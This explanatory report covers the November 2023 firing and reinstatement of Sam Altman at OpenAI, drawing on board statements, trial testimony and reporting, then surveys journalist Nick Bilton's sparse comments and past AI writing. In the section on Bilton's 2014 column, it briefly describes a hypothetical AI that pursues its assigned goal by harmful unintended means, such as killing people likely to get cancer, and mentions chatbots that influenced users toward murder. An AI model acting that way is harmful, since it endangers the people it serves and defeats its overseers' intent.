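# Nick Bilton on Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI, November 2023

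## Altman's firing and return, and the evidence on why it happened

Nick Bilton, a journalist who covers technology companies and their leaders, was a special correspondent at Vanity Fair in November 2023. That month the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. Searches found no article by Bilton about the firing, so any account of his view has to begin with the event and what participants and other reporters have established about its causes.

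### How a charity came to control the company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-level ability in every subject, benefits all of humanity. Money ran short within a few years. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman told a court in 2026 that the founders saw how much computing power further progress would take in 2017, when OpenAI's software beat the top human players of the video game Dota 2. Musk accepted the idea of a for-profit arm but wanted control of it and most of its equity. The talks failed, Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, and he left the board in February 2018. Altman and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but Altman estimated that they needed hundreds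 of millions, and later billions.

The remaining directors approved a capped-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment and sell products but limited what investors could earn. OpenAI restructured this way in 2019. Microsoft became the main investor and eventually put in about $13 billion, including $10 billion in 2023, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Fortune (2023), drawing on documents from that year's deal, described OpenAI as essentially lending itself to Microsoft until it had repaid the investment and more.

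None of this gave Microsoft a vote on who ran OpenAI. The nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and its independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the firing. But the design had a weakness, because outside directors know mostly what management tells them. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought the structure could resist investor pressure, but that it needed the organization's leaders to keep the board informed.

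### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors made the decision: McCauley; Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman, the sixth director, as chairman but asked him to stay on as OpenAI's president. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman quit within hours.

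Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The phrase comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker (April 2026), which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman recalled telling people in his war room to relax because whatever was going to happen would happen, but he added that his phone records showed him on calls for more than twelve hours a day.

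Murati tried to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. That weekend the directors also spoke with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed the talks in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever remembered the other directors as far more favorable to the idea than he was. Toner has publicly disputed his account, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she arranged the call with Anthropic.

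Microsoft offered to take Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary, which gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the offer was a contingency plan and that he had wanted clarity from the board and a stable OpenAI, but had never demanded Altman's reinstatement. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had been instrumental both in the reinstatement and in choosing the new board.

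By Monday 20 November, hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. The count rose to more than 700 of about 770 employees. Those totals appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The directors still had the same legal powers as on Friday, but they faced losing almost all the staff. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would betray the mission. Toner answered, as he recalled, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case, and he signed the staff letter.

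Late on 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. He testified that he had felt angry and hurt and at first did not want to go back, and that he made the old board's departure a condition. Only D'Angelo kept his seat from the old board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. At the end of the month OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

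### Statements made that week

There are three competing explanations for the firing. The first is that the directors were defending safety against commercialization, the drive to turn OpenAI's research into products and revenue. The second is that they had stopped believing what Altman told them. The third is more political. Altman and his critics were fighting over board seats, on this account, and the critics acted while they had the votes. These explanations can all be partly true, and several episodes bear on more than one of them.

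The board's announcement most directly supports distrust as the reason for the firing. The directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them and that this had hindered them in exercising their responsibilities, and they gave no example. They also restated their commitment to the mission and their duty to uphold the charter, so readers could suppose that the complaint was really about safety. Sutskever encouraged that reading the same day, when he defended the decision to employees as the board doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

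On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave the opposite account in a memo to staff, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed in full. He wrote that the decision was not a response to wrongdoing or to anything related to the company's finances, business, safety, security or privacy practices, and he called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director, and he wrote that the announcement had surprised the executives, so he was relaying what he had gathered from roughly a day of conversations with the board. He was also trying to calm frightened employees. The memo is decent evidence that the directors had not cited a particular safety failure. It is weaker evidence about their general worries, because a board that distrusts its chief executive has reason to distrust his reports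 on safety too.

The commercialization theory started as outside conjecture. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that, according to "one leading theory", the board feared Altman was monetizing OpenAI's inventions before proper guardrails were in place. It also noted that nobody had verified the reasons for the firing.

### Toner's account in May 2024

Toner gave the fullest early account from a director six months later, in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her best-known example, that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She also said Altman had not told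 the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. On several occasions, she said, he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

By her account, Altman had an innocuous explanation each time, which is why the board took so long to act. In October 2023, two executives told the directors that they could not trust him and showed them screenshots as evidence. Gizmodo reported that executives had described the atmosphere he created as "psychological abuse."

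Toner had lost her seat over the affair and had an obvious interest in justifying the vote. Still, her account closely fits the wording of the board's 17 November statement, and it is specific enough for others to contradict. She rejected the rumor that a technical advance had frightened the board. She said the board could not tell whether OpenAI's safety processes worked because it could not rely on Altman's descriptions of them. On her account, safety was one reason the distrust mattered, and the firing can be explained without a separate dispute over the pace of products. She and McCauley did argue in The Economist that month that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", but they were drawing a lesson about AI companies in general.

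Toner also supplied the main evidence for a fight over board seats. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that put Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's. Altman was furious, and according to Toner he began lying to other directors to push her off the board. She said the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", so by her account the attempt to remove her confirmed doubts they already had.

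### Documents, interviews and sworn testimony

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the charity's purpose, and most of the people involved testified under oath in the case, *Musk v. Altman*, in 2025 and 2026. The central document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors in the fall of 2023. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots, and that he thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. So nearly everyone who signed the staff letter did so without having seen the case for the firing.

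Sutskever's deposition in October 2025 exposed weaknesses in the memo's case against Altman. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo named several colleagues as witnesses to particular incidents, but Sutskever conceded that he had not spoken to them because it had not occurred to him. He had also repeated thirdhand claims about how Altman left an earlier job at the startup incubator Y Combinator. He said that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that the board had rushed the process through inexperience. The accusations may still be true, but the memo and Murati's complaints are largely one body of evidence and should not count twice. Fortune (2024), citing The New York Times, had already reported that the board relied in part on Murati's criticism.

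Murati's own testimony backed Sutskever's memo on its most serious point. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. According to a reporter's courtroom notes, reproduced in Futurism's *Under Oath*, she paused for a long time when asked whether Altman was honest with her by the fall of 2023, then answered "not always". Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, which concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The episode is the best reason not to separate distrust of Altman too neatly from concerns about safety,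 because the alleged lie was about a safety check before a product's release.

Murati was also among those who did most to bring Altman back. In June 2026 she said that the board's decision could have been catastrophic for the company and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. This is compatible with her complaints about Altman, because it is a judgment about the consequences of firing him. Sutskever gave much the same reason for changing sides. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported from the trial that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

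Toner, McCauley and Sutskever each testified that an accumulation of incidents led them to fire Altman. Toner described "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause", and named Altman's honesty, his candor and his resistance to oversight. McCauley's "buckets of concerns" were resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders about a toxic culture in which others copied the dishonesty. She added that doubts about the board's control of the for-profit arm were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety most directly, testifying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

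Journalists had published similar accounts before the trial. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) traces the firing to concerns that Sutskever and Murati took to the independent directors. Lawyers later questioned Sutskever line by line about Keach Hagey's March 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal. He confirmed her report that he had been waiting until the makeup of the board would allow Altman's replacement. He disputed her account of how he expected employees to react, saying he thought they would have no strong feelings about the firing, not that they would cheer it.

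Farrow and Marantz had the broadest evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that, according to Farrow, they interviewed more than 100 people and obtained previously undisclosed internal memos and over 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them as saying the memos contained "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", many of which a reader might dismiss individually. They found no single piece of conclusive evidence. The board learned of one incident by chance, when an employee asked McCauley as she left a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there before completing a required safety review, and Altman had briefed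 the directors for hours without mentioning it.

Their reporting also contains the strongest evidence for the commercialization explanation. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a "superalignment" team, which Sutskever helped lead and which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between one and two percent. Researchers believed the better hardware was going to profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company shifted from research toward commercial products during her years there. The conflict over resources looks real, and it is connected to the firing through Sutskever, who was one of the four directors who voted Altman out. Yet his memo to the independent directors opened by charging that Altman lied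 and set executives against one another, which is a complaint more about trust than about products.

At trial, Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, testified "I was not trying to deceive the board", and called the firing an "incredible betrayal". Farrow and Marantz reported that when the directors pressed him after the firing to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he told them he could not change his personality. He does not recall saying it. After his return, Taylor and Summers oversaw an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the inquiry attributed the firing to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This agrees with Lightcap's memo and, on the loss of trust, with Toner's account. OpenAI never released a full report, and people at the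 company told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of disclosure shocked them. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but he had sued over OpenAI's change of purpose, and the jurors did not have to decide whether the directors were right about Altman.

The testimony about board seats explains the timing of the firing better than the motive. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until, he said, several directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. By November, the three independent directors and Sutskever made up four of the six votes. If Toner had left and an ally of Altman's had replaced her, the board would have split three to three, so the dispute over her paper gave his critics a reason to hurry. But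 the four were hardly a disciplined faction. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish such a paper, discussed Toner's removal with Altman, and at one point supported it, weeks before he voted with her to fire Altman.

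## What Bilton is on record as saying

Bilton's only known comment on the firing is a joke that whoever wrote a particular headline deserved a Pulitzer. An archive of his posts on X files it under OpenAI's announcement and dates it 18 November 2023, the day after the board removed Altman. The headline was in an attached image that the archive does not show, so it could have mocked the directors, mocked Altman or just contained a good pun. Bilton took no side on the decision. The archive holds only 31 of his posts, far too few to show that he wrote nothing else that week.

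Bilton worked at The New York Times from 2003 to 2016, first as a design editor and a researcher in its development labs, then as a technology columnist and lead writer of its Bits blog. He joined Vanity Fair in 2016. He also moved into film and television, writing and directing *Fake Famous* (2021), an HBO documentary about influencers, and working as a staff writer on the HBO drama *The Idol* (2023). In May 2026 Bari Weiss, the editor in chief of CBS News, made him executive producer of the news program *60 Minutes*. The Columbia Journalism Review article *'An Ice Cube That Is Melting'* (2026) quotes him saying of the period before that offer, "There was no part of me that wanted to come back to journalism." That may partly explain why he seems to have said so little publicly about Altman's firing and return, though he has not said so.

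### The podcast

Since early 2026 Bilton has had a regular place to talk about OpenAI on *The Nick, Dick and Paul Show* (iHeartPodcasts, 2026), a weekly podcast he hosts with Dick Costolo, a former chief executive of Twitter, and Paul Kedrosky, an investor and commentator. The Daily Beast's *New '60 Minutes' Producer's Cringe Side Hustle Revealed* drew attention to the show. Its episode list includes "Musk vs OpenAI", a 41-minute episode from 7 May 2026.

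That episode is the most likely place to find an opinion about Altman, but only its title is available, because the list gives no description and searches found no transcript. Given its date, the hosts recorded it before Altman testified on 12 May, in the third week of the trial (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). The episode's title also suggests a discussion of Musk's lawsuit, not the firing. Someone's opinion of Musk's charge that Altman "stole a charity" would not establish whether they thought the directors were right to distrust Altman or had handled his removal well.

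Other episodes are about AI more generally. In "When AI Kills", from April, the hosts discussed people whom chatbots had influenced, with consequences including murder. According to the episode description, they set aside the larger-scale dangers that week. "Is AI Conscious?" followed in June. According to the publisher's blurb, the three will explain "how the world might end (and how we might still save it)". This suggests that Bilton is interested in AI's dangers, but a blurb about all three hosts is poor evidence of his own views.

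The show's small audience may help explain why nobody seems to have quoted him from it. When The Daily Beast looked in May, the most-watched episode on YouTube had 714 views, not counting people who listened elsewhere. The Daily Beast and CJR quote interviews from the weeks around his CBS appointment, but those are about television and his qualifications and do not mention Altman.

### Writing on AI risk, 2014 and 2023

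Bilton said more about AI in his magazine and newspaper writing. The most detailed account of that writing comes from Rusty Foster, who writes the newsletter Today in Tabs and strongly dislikes Bilton's work. The day after CBS hired Bilton, Foster went back through the old columns and quoted from two pieces about AI.

The earlier one, from 2014, was about the risk of losing control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Bilton introduced AI by telling readers to ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about the weather, or to tell her they were drunk. "Her answers are artificially intelligent," he wrote. According to Foster, he then discussed a hypothetical medical robot that cures cancer, "self-replicating nanobots" and autonomous weapons.

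These are quite different fears. Stories about a cancer-curing robot usually concern a machine that pursues the goal it was given by means nobody wanted, such as killing the people most likely to develop cancer. The worry about nanobots is that tiny machines would keep copying themselves out of whatever material surrounded them, which would not require intelligence. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and fairly ordinary software could make them dangerous.

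Foster complains, persuasively, that Bilton never defines AI. Siri in 2014 could not do any of these things, and a reader who took it as the definition would have had little idea how it could lead to them. Foster's larger judgment, that the column was "aggressively vapid A.I. doom-marketing", is less well supported. He jokes that AI's first real victims turned out to be writers of baffling metaphors, but he does not say what Bilton was marketing or argue that the scenarios were impossible.

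Bilton returned to the subject in Vanity Fair in 2023. Foster says he repeated his questions from 2014 and claimed that most of the technologies in question had been "realized in just under six months". Foster wonders which six months Bilton meant. The fragment Foster quotes could refer to everything on the 2014 list, in which case the claim was wrong, since nobody had built self-replicating nanobots. It could also refer only to chatbots and image generators, as a loose description of a period when such products were arriving quickly.

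Foster also writes that Bilton returned to AI "seemingly for the first time" since 2014. That would be a surprising gap for someone who wrote about technology throughout those nine years. Foster hedged the remark, gave no evidence for it and was writing a takedown quickly. Searches turned up nothing to confirm it, so the claim is too weakly supported to treat as fact.

On 2 October 2023, Andrew Tobias, who blogs mostly about money and politics, recommended a Vanity Fair article by Bilton on the promise and menace of AI and asked whether anyone had ever written about it so engagingly (Tobias, 2023, *And — For All Our Flaws — We Were Such A NICE Species*). He added that he knew, or thought he knew, what to do about climate change, Ukraine and the Supreme Court, but not about AI. The article he recommended is probably the one Foster quotes, though neither man gives its title.

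Bilton was writing about AI as a possible menace less than two months before the firing. That is weak evidence that he would have sympathized with a board that many people took to be defending safety, because people who shared his worry disagreed about Altman, and some changed their minds within a week. Sutskever, who helped lead the superalignment team, supported the firing and then opposed it within days.

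Foster's most concrete criticism of Bilton as a writer on technological danger concerns a Times column about smartwatches, not AI. In it, Bilton asked whether the watches might cause cancer. Russell Brandom of The Verge attacked the piece, and the Times added a long set of notes and corrections that, according to Today in Tabs, walked back its entire premise. In that column, at least, Bilton gave a speculative danger far more weight than the evidence supported.

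### *Hatching Twitter*

Bilton's fullest account of a technology company removing its leaders is *Hatching Twitter* (2013), which follows Twitter's four founders, Evan Williams, Jack Dorsey, Noah Glass and Biz Stone. In 2006 Williams, who was paying for the project, pushed Glass out after Dorsey threatened to leave if Glass stayed. In 2008 Williams and the company's investors removed Dorsey as chief executive, and Williams took the job himself. Dorsey kept a seat on the board and lobbied the other directors, who replaced Williams as chief executive in 2010.

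That last removal is the book's central episode. *Nick Bilton*, a page from the American science radio program Science Friday, describes it as a boardroom coup by people Williams had hired. Costolo, whom Williams had brought in as chief operating officer, replaced him. Costolo then ran Twitter until 2015, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Dick Costolo* (2022).

Bilton gives business reasons for these changes. Twitter crashed constantly under Dorsey, and investors came to think Williams was too slow to make decisions. But Bilton puts more weight on the founders' relationships, as the subtitle, *A True Story of Money, Power, Friendship and Betrayal*, suggests. They had been friends or close colleagues, and in his telling each removal is also a personal betrayal, often prompted by an earlier one. Dorsey helped get rid of Glass, lost his own job to Williams two years later, and spent the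 next two years getting even.

The legal scholar Tim Wu, reviewing the book for The Washington Post in December 2013, described its founders as "mediocrities, narcissists and mopers" who put as much time into scheming, self-promotion and self-destruction as into anything else. Wu was judging the portraits more than the accuracy of the events, but his description does capture how little principle Bilton credits his subjects with. There was apparently no lasting grudge between them, since Wu was a guest on the podcast in February 2026 to discuss a book of his own.

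No source found for this report has Bilton comparing Twitter with OpenAI, so the comparison here is not his, and he may well reject it. At both companies, a founder on the board helped remove the chief executive, who later returned, Dorsey to an executive role in 2011 and Altman within five days. The approach of *Hatching Twitter* would suit the fight over Toner's seat and Sutskever's long wait for a friendlier board.

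It would fit less well with what the directors stood to gain. Twitter's investors had money at stake, and Williams got Dorsey's job. Ambition is harder to defend as an explanation at OpenAI, because none of the four directors who voted against Altman took his place, the three independent ones held no equity, and they were responsible for a charity's mission. Twitter also had nothing like the staff letter that reversed Altman's removal, so a story confined to a few founders and directors would leave out the employees who decided the outcome at OpenAI.

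### Critics and defenders

People have long complained about Bilton's prose. Leah Finnegan of Gawker called him "the worst New York Times columnist" in 2014, and an anonymous reader of *Hatching Twitter* collected its clumsiest sentences on a blog. CJR quotes a June 2026 Page Six report as saying that Bilton seemed to have given up on journalism's purpose to join the "elite crowd" he was meant to cover. That criticism matters more than the complaints about his prose for anything he might say about Altman.

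Page Six cited an unnamed person close to Bilton who firmly denied that his reporting had ever been soft on technology moguls. Dylan Byers of the news site Puck, also quoted by CJR, described him as "instinctive, aggressive, suspicious of concentrated wealth and power, deeply thoughtful". Neither source is disinterested, since the first was defending Bilton anonymously and Byers says he knows him. Page Six reported the criticism without saying who made it.

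His work contains evidence for each side. *Hatching Twitter* does not seem written to please its subjects. Shareholders who sued Twitter over its user figures sought his testimony about a 2016 Vanity Fair article on the company under Dorsey, and he successfully fought the demand on First Amendment grounds. He was also a producer of *The Inventor* (2019), a documentary about Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, though Holmes was already disgraced by then and easy to criticize.

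However, Bilton co-wrote Vanity Fair's annual New Establishment list of powerful people for several years, and he now hosts a podcast with Dick Costolo, who took over Twitter in the coup Bilton wrote about. The podcast shows that he is on friendly working terms with a former subject, and its publisher advertises the hosts' "insider access". But it began more than twelve years after the book came out, so it isn't evidence that he softened the book for Costolo's sake.
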